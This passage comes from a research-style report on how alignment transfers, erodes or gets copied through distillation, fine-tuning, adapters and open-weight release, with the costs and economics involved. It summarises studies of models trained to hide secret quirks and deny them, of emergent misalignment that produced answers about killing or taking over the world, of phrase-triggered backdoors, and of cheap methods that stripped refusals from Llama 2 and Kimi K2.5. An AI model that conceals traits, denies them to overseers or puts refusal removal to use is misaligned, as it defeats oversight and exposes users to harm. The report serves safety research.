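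The comparison is somewhat biased against the student models. Li, Zhen and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful, so a model that reasons at length has more chances to fail. Some students also started as base models, which had little safety training to lose.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 120 models through 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. The table gives some of the models' scores out of 100.

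| Model | Safety alignment | Jailbreak robustness | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6 | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B distilled from R1 | 73.4 | 43.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B distilled from R1 | 83.0 | 46.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3 8B distilled from R1 | 88.8 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.4 | 51.8 | 67.2 |

All three students score well below R1 on safety alignment, which measures how reliably a model avoids harmful content. R1's score comes from a hosted version with any filters left on. The Llama student's 2.6 is for adversarial robustness, which here means accuracy on language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive, after someone has altered the wording to mislead the model. It does not measure refusals. Guessing would score far above 2.6 on questions with two or three possible answers, so the student probably failed to give usable answers. Its reasoning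 may have hit the 2,048-token limit, although the Qwen3 student did well with the same limit.

Another distillation method did much less damage. IDA, the method behind the Cogito models, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's adversarial robustness only moderately and raised that of Qwen2.5 14B. Deniz and colleagues attribute the difference to whose text the student trains on. Ordinary distillation minimises

−Σ log p_S(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

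where p_S is the student's probability for each token and x is text that the teacher wrote. The loss keeps falling as the student puts more probability on the teacher's exact words, which can make it overconfident and brittle when a question changes slightly. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. The simplest version minimises

Σ [log p_S(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) − log p_T(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)]

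where p_T is the teacher's probability and x is now the student's own text, so the teacher corrects the mistakes that the student actually makes. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a compatible vocabulary. R1's vocabulary does not match those of its students.

On 50 altered sentences, the IDA version of Llama had activations close to the original model's (an average cosine of 0.83), while the R1 version's were almost unrelated to the original's (0.09). This confirms that R1 distillation changed the model far more than IDA did, but doesn't establish why. The Qwen3 student also learned from R1's text and remained robust, which is a problem for the explanation.

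The teacher's alignment can matter more than the training method. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made models harmful through narrow fine-tuning, then retrained them with an aligned teacher on general questions not specifically about safety. Training on the teacher's text, training on its full token probabilities, and on-policy distillation all restored alignment almost to its original level.

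Distillation can therefore preserve or even restore safety under favourable conditions. In this experiment, the teacher and student came from the same model, and the student had previously been safe. DeepSeek's students learned from a teacher of a different lineage, using text meant to teach reasoning. Developers who distil models this way can't expect safety to transfer with the reasoning ability. Li, Zhen and colleagues argue that developers should make safety an explicit objective of distillation, and they regard the proportions of safety, reasoning and other data as critical to the result.

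### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A teacher model can also pass on a trait that its text does not appear to express, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the plain number sequences and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. This copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than a copy trained on numbers from a model that had not been told to love owls.

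The result also held for other animals and for trees, and when the training data was code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. Training on a misaligned teacher's reasoning made the student misaligned even when the researchers had kept only examples with correct answers and harmless content. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as detectors could reliably find the traits in the data.

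When the teacher and the student had different base models, the effect mostly disappeared. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen2.5 model. Preferences did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a common starting point matters. A simplified version is short. Let the student start with weights θ₀, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ, with Δ small. If the matrix J describes how a small change in weights alters the model's outputs on the training text, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step towards those outputs, using squared error, changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. How far this step points towards the teacher depends on

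Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the text is about, imitating the teacher can't move the student away from it, and will usually move it closer. A student with unrelated starting weights has no such guarantee, because Δ no longer describes the difference between the two models.

Within a lineage, the effect can be large. Askin and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B using teachers that gave misaligned answers 83% of the time on average. Students trained on the teachers' text still gave misaligned answers 58% of the time after misaligned answers had been filtered out of it, compared with 7% for the original model. Students trained by on-policy distillation did so 67% of the time, even though they wrote all the training text themselves. With mathematics problems instead of general questions, the rates ranged from 25% to 32% across methods. When one misaligned model wrote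 the text and another scored it, the student's misbehaviour resembled the scoring model's. Checking the training text can therefore miss problems that checking the teacher would reveal.

Preferences do not always transfer, even when teacher and student start from the same model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment with three open models, each acting as both teacher and student. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. Yet Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. Training on chess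 moves generally transferred preferences less well than training on numbers. The study does not test any explanation for why Ministral showed almost no effect.

There is also evidence that some preferences cross between model families. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), from the LASR Labs research programme, found that positive sentiment towards Ronald Reagan or Catholicism passed from a Gemma teacher to Llama, Qwen and newer Gemma students through filtered answers to everyday questions. The students named the favoured subject in 6% to 96% of answers, while control models never did. This may be a different effect from the one in the number experiments, because ordinary prose can carry faint associations that many models detect.

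In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo again used numbers as training data. They tested small Pythia and OLMo models, whose makers have published versions with different starting weights and pretraining data. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and by how many percentage points its preference typically rose in those cases.

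| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

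Every condition showed more transfer than chance would produce, so a common starting point isn't necessary, though it makes the effect much larger. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. Pythia and OLMo also have similar vocabularies, and a fondness for an animal is a very simple trait.

Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only these frequencies. Within a single model, the random numbers kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. An unrelated model could also learn from such a pattern of frequencies.

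On-policy distillation transferred behaviour between different models more easily. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. The students' text didn't mention bears, but the teacher could still assign extra probability to the word. In a related test that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the effect.

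More complicated traits may depend more on lineage. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, worked with 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had trained each version to have a secret quirk, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to deny having it. They distilled each version into the original Llama assistant, using answers to everyday requests. When asked directly, the students admitted the quirk in 65% of answers at the point in training when they did so most often, compared with 22% for the teachers. The quirk seems to have transferred more readily than the habit of hiding it.

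Students built from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on identical data reached only 18%. They were both much smaller and more distantly related, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lineage. A 70-billion-parameter student that shared the teacher's pretraining but had different post-training reached 63%, so the starting weights did not have to match exactly.

### Harmful datasets and their repair

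Anyone can use a published dataset without access to the model or the people that produced it. The best-known harmful example contains about 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on such code and asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. This was the original case of emergent misalignment, and it suggested that training on a small dataset could make a model's behaviour worse in general.

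Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models. They trained each on 5,400 code examples and held back another 600 for testing. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. They gave the models 240 unfinished sentences to complete, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence by ending the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, and by tracking the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

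Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned in both training runs. Three other models did so in only one run. Across the models, the effect tended to increase with the number of parameters (a correlation of 0.67).

Small models are also vulnerable to harmful data. Askin and colleagues produced high rates of misalignment in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by training them on bad advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries. Insecure code teaches bad character rather indirectly, and a model may need to be large to generalise from it. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were also more susceptible when the training data was medical.

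In the same experiments, misalignment tended to appear late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of the coding skill with no detectable misalignment. Developers can therefore often avoid accidental misalignment by testing several checkpoints and using an earlier one, but this doesn't prevent someone who wants a misaligned model from training for longer.

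Askin and colleagues built a dataset covering every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), with a good and a bad answer to each question. They trained models on the bad answers from one combination and tested them on all the others. Misalignment spread widely, but more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring would be more likely to misbehave as a sports tutor than as a critic of medical writing. Misaligned models are also easy to repair, at least if they were once aligned.

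They then trained the misaligned models on good answers from a single cell. Almost any cell brought misaligned answers close to zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that alignment returns more readily than misalignment spreads because of the earlier safety training. That fits the success of TRACE's patches, but it gives little reason to expect that a few thousand good answers about sport would create broad alignment in a base model that never had any.

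### Recipes that turn principles into data

*Open Character Training* (Maiya et al., 2025) sets out a complete method for giving an assistant a stable character from a written description of the behaviour the developer wants. The developer writes this description, called a constitution, as a short list of first-person statements about how the assistant thinks and behaves. A stronger model answers a range of prompts with the constitution included, and the model being trained answers the same prompts without it. Training on these pairs teaches the model to prefer the stronger model's in-character answers.

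In the next stage, the student generates its own training data by writing reflections on its character and holding conversations with another copy of itself. The developer then fine-tunes the student on this data. The finished model keeps the character even without the constitution in its instructions.

Maiya and colleagues trained 11 characters into three open models, with little effect on general benchmarks. These characters withstood prompts designed to break them better than characters created through instructions or by adding directions to the models' activations. One character was deeply caring and another malevolent, so the method doesn't depend on the principles being good. Publishing it therefore helps anyone who wants to shape a model's character, for whatever purpose.

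Developers can also use a written description to generate documents about the behaviour, such as articles about a fictional assistant with a particular trait, and fine-tune the model on those. The form of the data affects whether the model can describe its own behaviour. According to Prasanna and colleagues, the Llama models with secret quirks readily described them after training on such documents, before further training taught the models to deny having them. Models trained instead on transcripts of the quirk in action could rarely describe it.

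Small choices in how training documents are written can affect student models in ways that a test of the teacher misses. Tang and colleagues used documents to give their on-policy teachers a preference for bears. Moving the statements of preference from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher about as biased as before, but its students picked up much less of the preference. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened the transfer. Two developers could use nearly the same training method and get models that behave alike but have different effects as teachers.

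The model that generates the data may also fail to follow the written principles, or the student model may learn something else from its answers. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *DART* when they taught Llama-3-8B to judge when a question requires recognising real differences between groups. For instance, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic to run its religious education, but a software company has no reason to consider an applicant's ethnicity. They gave a teacher model the correct verdicts and told it to explain each one briefly without repeating harmful content.

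Training on the explanations raised the student's accuracy from 39% to 68%, but some of its own explanations became more harmful. In the diocese case, it reached the right verdict but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. Pan and colleagues then compared the student's explanations with those of the original model, had the teacher rewrite the ones that had got worse, and trained the student again. This cut the number of worsened explanations by 72.6% with no loss of accuracy. The explanations they repaired came from their test questions, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

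### Passing on skill without the teacher's traits

A developer who distils a capable but untrusted model wants its skill without its hidden traits. Prasanna and colleagues tested several ways to separate the two, using a Qwen3 teacher that was good at mathematics and a Llama 3.3 70B student. They gave the teacher a favourite animal, as a harmless stand-in for misalignment, and removed every answer that appeared to refer to it. The training data was 60% everyday requests and 40% olympiad mathematics, because mathematics alone did not pass on much of the preference.

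After ordinary distillation, the student named the teacher's animal 34% of the time. The table compares this with several alternatives.

| Training data | Names the animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 different examples, used once | 34% | 77% |
| Same, with the questions reworded | 22% | 78% |
| Same, with the answers reworded in sections | 11% | 73% |
| Same, with whole answers reworded | 5% | 53% |
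| 1,000 different examples, used 16 times | 2% | About the same as ordinary distillation |

The student did the rewording itself. When it reworded whole answers, it often shortened them, which probably removed some of the reasoning that made them useful. Repeating a small set of examples was simpler and worked much better. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that repetition leads the student to memorise wordings before it can learn the faint pattern that carries the preference, but they have not shown this.

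In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the student during training that it has the unwanted trait, then remove that instruction afterwards. The student can then treat the trait as part of the instruction instead of adopting it. This preserved the mathematical skill and greatly reduced the preference when the instruction named the right animal. A general statement about loving animals was much less effective, which is a serious drawback when the unwanted trait has not been identified.

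Adding the student's own answers to the data reduced the preference and the gain in mathematics together, and worked no better than ordinary distillation. None of these methods has been tested on a teacher with harmful aims. Prasanna and colleagues tried teachers with emergent misalignment, but the training that made them misaligned also left them with little mathematical skill to pass on.

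## What copying costs and how fast it spreads

A developer who gives a model a chosen behaviour pays for methods research, data, training, evaluation, and upkeep once people use the model. Someone who copies the behaviour avoids most of the first three costs but still pays for evaluation and upkeep, which published accounts often leave out.

### Which costs a copier avoids

The biggest saving is on pretraining, which comes before any alignment work. Anyone who starts from a released base model avoids this cost, whatever the model's size. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that pretraining a small academic model with 4 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens would cost about $26,000 at consumer cloud prices.

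Research costs more than the published result suggests, because it includes pilots and failed attempts. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares ways to train a classifier for dangerous prompts, is unusual in reporting computing time and spending for the whole project. The project used 109 hours on rented consumer graphics cards, for $88.60, and the main experiment's training runs took only 45 of those hours.

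Data can cost more than training. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) used about 2.5 million requests to other models, with about 10 billion input tokens, to teach code-completion models not to hallucinate. People who reuse such a dataset don't pay for those requests. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that one full cycle of reinforcement learning for safety took 232 to 240 hours on A100s, an older data-centre GPU, whereas someone who copies alignment by adding a weight difference does no training.

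A company's costs are much higher than those of these academic projects. A rough estimate by Interconnects puts all of Llama 3.1's post-training at more than $50 million. The estimate doesn't separate out what Meta spent on safety, but even a tenth of it would be more than a thousand times the computing cost of fine-tuning or safety training in any of these projects.

Maintaining a copy is harder to avoid. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Someone who runs a copy has to find such faults alone or wait for someone else to publish a fix. They also have to repeat the transfer whenever they move to a new base model, and the old weight difference or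 adapter may not fit it.

### Checking whether the copy worked

Once research, data and training are nearly free, most of the remaining cost is in testing what the copy does. *Synthetic Hallucinations* used about 1,100 hours on H100 GPUs, roughly 500 of them for evaluation, and completed 427 evaluation jobs but only 35 training runs. Someone who copied the finished weights would save the training hours but still need much of the evaluation.

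Adversarial testing can take longer than safety training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) lists about 0.3 hours for one kind of safety training and 16 hours for another, but about 45 hours on an H200, a newer GPU, for training an adaptive attacker, which learns to get around a model's defences. Many comparisons of compute would leave out this testing time. *Two to Tango* (2026), for example, compares the GPU-hours of several methods for safe fine-tuning but excludes evaluation.

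Small mistakes can do a lot of damage when the training is this light. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made models refuse more reliably by training them on just 100 harmful requests, less than 1% of what the rival methods used. They steered a copy of the model with a refusal direction, used its answers to pick out 50 tokens typical of refusals, and trained the original model to match the steered copy on those tokens alone. When they picked the tokens from the unsteered model's answers instead, the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B rose from 1% to 75% on one benchmark. The chosen tokens included formatting tokens, and the model had learned to insert paragraph breaks instead of refusing. Testing the models on seven safety benchmarks and five capability benchmarks was a much larger task than training them on 100 requests.

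Standard tests are cheap, however. A typical benchmark in *Synthetic Hallucinations* took eight minutes on eight H100s, or about one GPU-hour, so a dozen similar tests would cost less than $50. Looking for problems that no standard test covers is more expensive. Syed, for example, needed random vectors to discover that a mapped direction was working for the wrong reason. A copier can also skip the checks, which makes copying almost free but leaves the model's users to bear the risk.

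### The price of adding and removing behaviour

Training an adapter takes much less hardware than full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt trained their adapters for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single GB10, the chip in a desktop machine, while full fine-tuning of the same model on the same 6,000 examples needed eight H100s. After training on insecure code, the assistant with the adapter gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned one. Full fine-tuning did produce broad misalignment when the training data was bad medical advice. But because the two methods can give different results, a developer who switches from full fine-tuning to adapters can't rely on tests of fully fine-tuned models.

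Removing behaviour is about as cheap as adding it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reports that in 2023 Lermen and colleagues used an adapter to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. In a more recent safety evaluation by researchers from Brown, Imperial College London and other institutions, one tester spent less than $500 on computing and about ten hours of work to cut the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 from 100% to 5% while keeping its core capabilities, according to an automated summary titled *Kimi K2.5*. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about seven times as much computation to train as Llama 2 70B, so the cost of removal seems to have grown more slowly than the computation used in training.

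The table converts GPU-hours to dollars at an assumed $3 an hour. The SafeSteer amount is a guess based on the size of its training set.

| What the money paid for | Date | Resources | Approximate cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model (for comparison) | May 2026 | 320 billion tokens | $26,000 | *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* |
| Reducing hallucinations in code, including evaluation but not data | June 2026 | 1,100 H100-hours | $3,300 | *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* |
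| A full cycle of reinforcement learning for safety | October 2025 | 232–240 A100-hours | $700 | *Certifiable Safe RLHF* |
| Full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model | July 2026 | Eight H100s | $24 for each hour | Drake and Eberstadt |
| Adapter for the same model | July 2026 | One desktop GPU | – | Drake and Eberstadt |
| Consistency training of one model | May 2026 | 6–30 hours on a hosted service | $2–17 | *On-Policy Consistency Training* |
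| Safety tuning from 100 requests | June 2026 | Models of up to 8 billion parameters | Probably under $10 | Li, An and colleagues |
| Adding a weight difference | 2025 | No training | Close to zero | Lin and colleagues |
| Removing refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B | 2023 | One adapter | Under $200 | Toh and Jain |
| Removing refusals from Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | About ten hours of work | Under $500 | *Kimi K2.5* |

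These methods don't all achieve the same result. *SafeSteer* works only on models that can already refuse, and its gains varied by model. The average attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama-3-8B. Finding the refusal direction also took another 320 requests, half of them harmful.

Removing refusals is also easier to check than adding them. Someone who removes them can ask a few dozen dangerous questions and see whether the model answers, but checking added refusals means looking for rare failures among requests nobody has thought of yet.

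### Two effects of falling costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of what happens when AI training gets cheaper. A developer invests i dollars in computing. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into a level of performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same investment yields higher performance, which helps the richest developers too.

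Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of actors with different budgets. At first, none of them can train a model with some new capability. The largest investor does so first, and smaller ones follow as the price falls and they can afford it. By then the largest investor has more advanced capabilities, so it keeps its lead even as the earlier ones spread. This outcome can change if performance has a ceiling, because the others then catch up, or if the leader publishes its weights, because the others then don't have to pay for training.

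The access effect clearly applies to alignment behaviour. A small company can now add refusals or a stable character to a model for a few dollars if someone else has released a suitable starting point. Here the price falls abruptly when a developer publishes weights or data, rather than gradually as chips and algorithms improve. The same methods can remove refusals or install a malevolent character, so the effect applies to those uses too.

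The performance effect is harder to demonstrate for alignment. Cheaper methods let a rich laboratory train more behaviours and test them more thoroughly for the same money, though it may spend the savings elsewhere. Models have little left to gain on the simplest measures. Before *SafeSteer* was applied, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 0.19% of the requests in AdvBench. Followers can match that, so a leader's advantage is more likely to last in behaviour that is expensive to test, such as honesty during a long unsupervised task.

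The model also leaves out that AI systems can need better alignment as they become more capable. An image classifier with 93% accuracy was as useful in 2021 as in 2017, but a refusal rate that is adequate for a weak AI system may be inadequate for one that can break into a company's network, because each failure does more harm. As capabilities spread, copiers therefore need better alignment than what they could have copied a year earlier.

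### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

According to Pilz and colleagues, the largest investors will probably be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, and society's ability to prepare depends on how long those capabilities take to spread. Researchers estimate this delay for open-weight models by matching an open model with an older closed one that performs about as well.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on Artificial Analysis's general index and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The resulting lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from January to late May 2026. It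 combines many benchmarks into one index and recalculates the index on random resamples of the scores. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is lenient, and requiring the open model to score higher outright lengthens the average lag from four months to six.

Mozilla, which promotes open models, used measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. From a fit to these measurements, it estimated that closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a method inspired by item response theory, which estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are.

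Other estimates cover narrower skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested hacking by giving models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and running them on simulated networks, including one where a full attack takes 32 steps. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) measured hacking with a version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, adds a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture.

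| Source | Date in 2026 | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General index, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | General index, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | January–May | General index, daily average | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | May | Five domains, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
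| AISI | July | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the choice of test. AISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks, but in the simulated networks it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's average has risen slightly, from three months in the period up to October 2025, while AISI's range has come down from 6–10 months. All the estimates are probably a little low, since labs don't always release their best models, and Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

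A lag of several months can still matter less than it seems, because open models are often much cheaper to run. AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

None of these figures measures alignment, and some evidence suggests open models are further behind on alignment than on capability. The evaluation of Kimi K2.5 found capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but fewer refusals of dangerous requests and more misaligned behaviour. The Next Web drew a similar conclusion in its headline, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that repeating the request a few times got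 past the refusal. Safety training is cheap, at least for small models, so cost alone is unlikely to explain why open models are further behind on alignment.

### Many models on a few bases

Public sites host millions of models, and Toh and Jain note that a substantial share are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of comparatively few base releases. They give no counts, but developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, for example. This concentration makes copying more useful, because a weight difference, adapter or patch works best between models descended from the same base. A correction for one popular base can therefore be used on thousands of its descendants.

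Suppose that a correction costs F to develop, a to apply to one model and c to check in one model. Correcting N descendants then costs

F + N(a + c)

F is paid once, and a is tiny. The patch in *TRACE*, for example, takes half a second to add. The cost of checking grows with the number of models, because each descendant has been changed in its own way and we learn little about the others by testing one. If a thorough check took 45 GPU-hours, as the adaptive attacker did, checking 170,000 models at $3 per GPU-hour would cost about $23 million. Nobody would check them all, and most probably have few users, but the estimate shows why applying the same correction to many models doesn't assure us that it works in each one.

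Flaws spread more easily than corrections. A model inherits its base's faults by default, unless later training happens to remove them. A correction reaches the model only if its owner installs it. A model is also more likely to pick up hidden traits when trained on text from a related model than from an unrelated one. A method for removing refusals from a popular base is likely to work on many of its descendants. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

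A flawed open-weight model is hard to recall because so many copies are in circulation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and OpenAI can't withdraw those copies as it withdrew the faulty version of GPT-4o. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently in different countries. Anyone involved can introduce a harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor that stays hidden until a particular phrase triggers it, and everyone who builds on that version may receive the behaviour without knowing its source.

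## Free-riding on safety investment

Free-riding means benefiting from safety work without paying a share of its cost. For example, someone can copy a model's refusals for a few dollars after another company has paid for the research, data and training behind them. This often harms nobody, but it can weaken the original developer's reason to do such work again.

### Safety work as a public good

Whether a market will pay for something depends largely on whether its owner can exclude people who don't pay and whether one person's use leaves less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives international examples of all four combinations. An oil reserve is a private good, because its owners can exclude others and oil can be burned only once. A satellite network is a club good, because its operator can exclude people but an additional user leaves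 no less for the rest. Ocean fish stocks are a common good, because they are open to everyone and easy to deplete. A stable climate is a public good, because nobody can exclude others from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else.

Alignment behaviour doesn't run out when people copy it, so it is either a club good or a public good, depending on how the developer releases it. A hosted model is close to a club good because its developer can turn customers away, although those it admits may still distil the model. Once the weights or the training data are on a public site, the developer can't take them back, and its safety work becomes something like a public good. A licence may bar some users, such as companies above a revenue threshold, but it excludes them in practice only if the developer can enforce it.

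Safety work also contributes to a second good, a world with fewer AI accidents. Blomquist and colleagues mainly have this good in mind when they argue that markets may provide too little safety. A company pays the whole cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit, and it can hope to benefit from measures that others pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the incentive to invest is weaker when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, if someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the system's developer does not.

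That problem would exist even if copying were impossible. Cheap copying adds another problem, because a developer that paid to train a behaviour into its model may lose some of the resulting advantage when others copy that behaviour.

### When reuse costs the developer something

A hospital that copies an open model's refusals into a system for its own patient records takes no business from the developer, unless it would otherwise have bought the developer's service. It may also help the developer by reporting faults. Reuse lowers the developer's reason to invest in safety when the copier competes for the same customers and those customers would have chosen the original partly for its safety. Developers of closed models make a similar complaint about rivals who distil their models, though they mostly lose an advantage in capability.

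Suppose a piece of safety work costs $4 million and would bring its developer $10 million in extra business if nobody copied it. If rivals copy it and take $3 million of that business, the work is still worth doing for the developer. If they take $7 million, it isn't, even though the copiers and their users may gain far more than $4 million. A thousand hospitals can copy the work without affecting the developer's decision if they take none of its business. The number of free-riders is therefore a poor measure of how much free-riding reduces investment.

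Research in other industries supports this distinction. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) studied 800,000 scientific publications by companies between 1980 and 2015 and the patents that cited them. They found that companies produced more research when they used it in their own inventions, and less when their rivals used it. The analogy with AI is imperfect, because a rival can build a competing product on a company's science, whereas few customers choose a language model mainly for its refusals. Losing exclusive use of safety work may therefore harm a developer less than losing exclusive use of a discovery.

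Copying can also affect how much research the copier does. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) reports that inventions from universities and public institutes replaced some of companies' own inventions and reduced their demand for internal research, while advances in abstract knowledge had little or no effect. By analogy, a company that can download a working safety adapter might employ fewer safety researchers, but a published theory of alignment would probably not change its plans. The smaller team is no loss if the adapter works perfectly, since the company has only avoided repeating someone else's research, but if the adapter fails, the company may have no researchers left who would notice.

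### A game between a developer and a specialist

Upstream developers can free-ride too. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a developer of a general-purpose model does less safety work because it knows that a downstream firm will have to make up the difference. The paper describes a game with two players. First, a regulator announces the minimum safety level, or floor, that applies to each of them. The players agree how to split the revenue. The developer then builds a model with safety level s₀, and the downstream firm adapts it for a particular use and raises the level to s₁. If either player drops out, both get nothing. Their profits, or utilities, are

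developer: δrs₁ − c₀s₀²

downstream firm: (1 − δ)rs₁ − c₁(s₁ − s₀)²

where r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work for each player. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the one before.

The downstream firm moves last. It adds safety until its share of the extra revenue no longer covers the extra cost, for a total addition of (1 − δ)r/2c₁. This amount doesn't depend on what the developer supplied, so the developer can treat it as given, and its own best choice is to supply δr/2c₀.

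Let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and let the players split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 in costs and keeps 0.1875.

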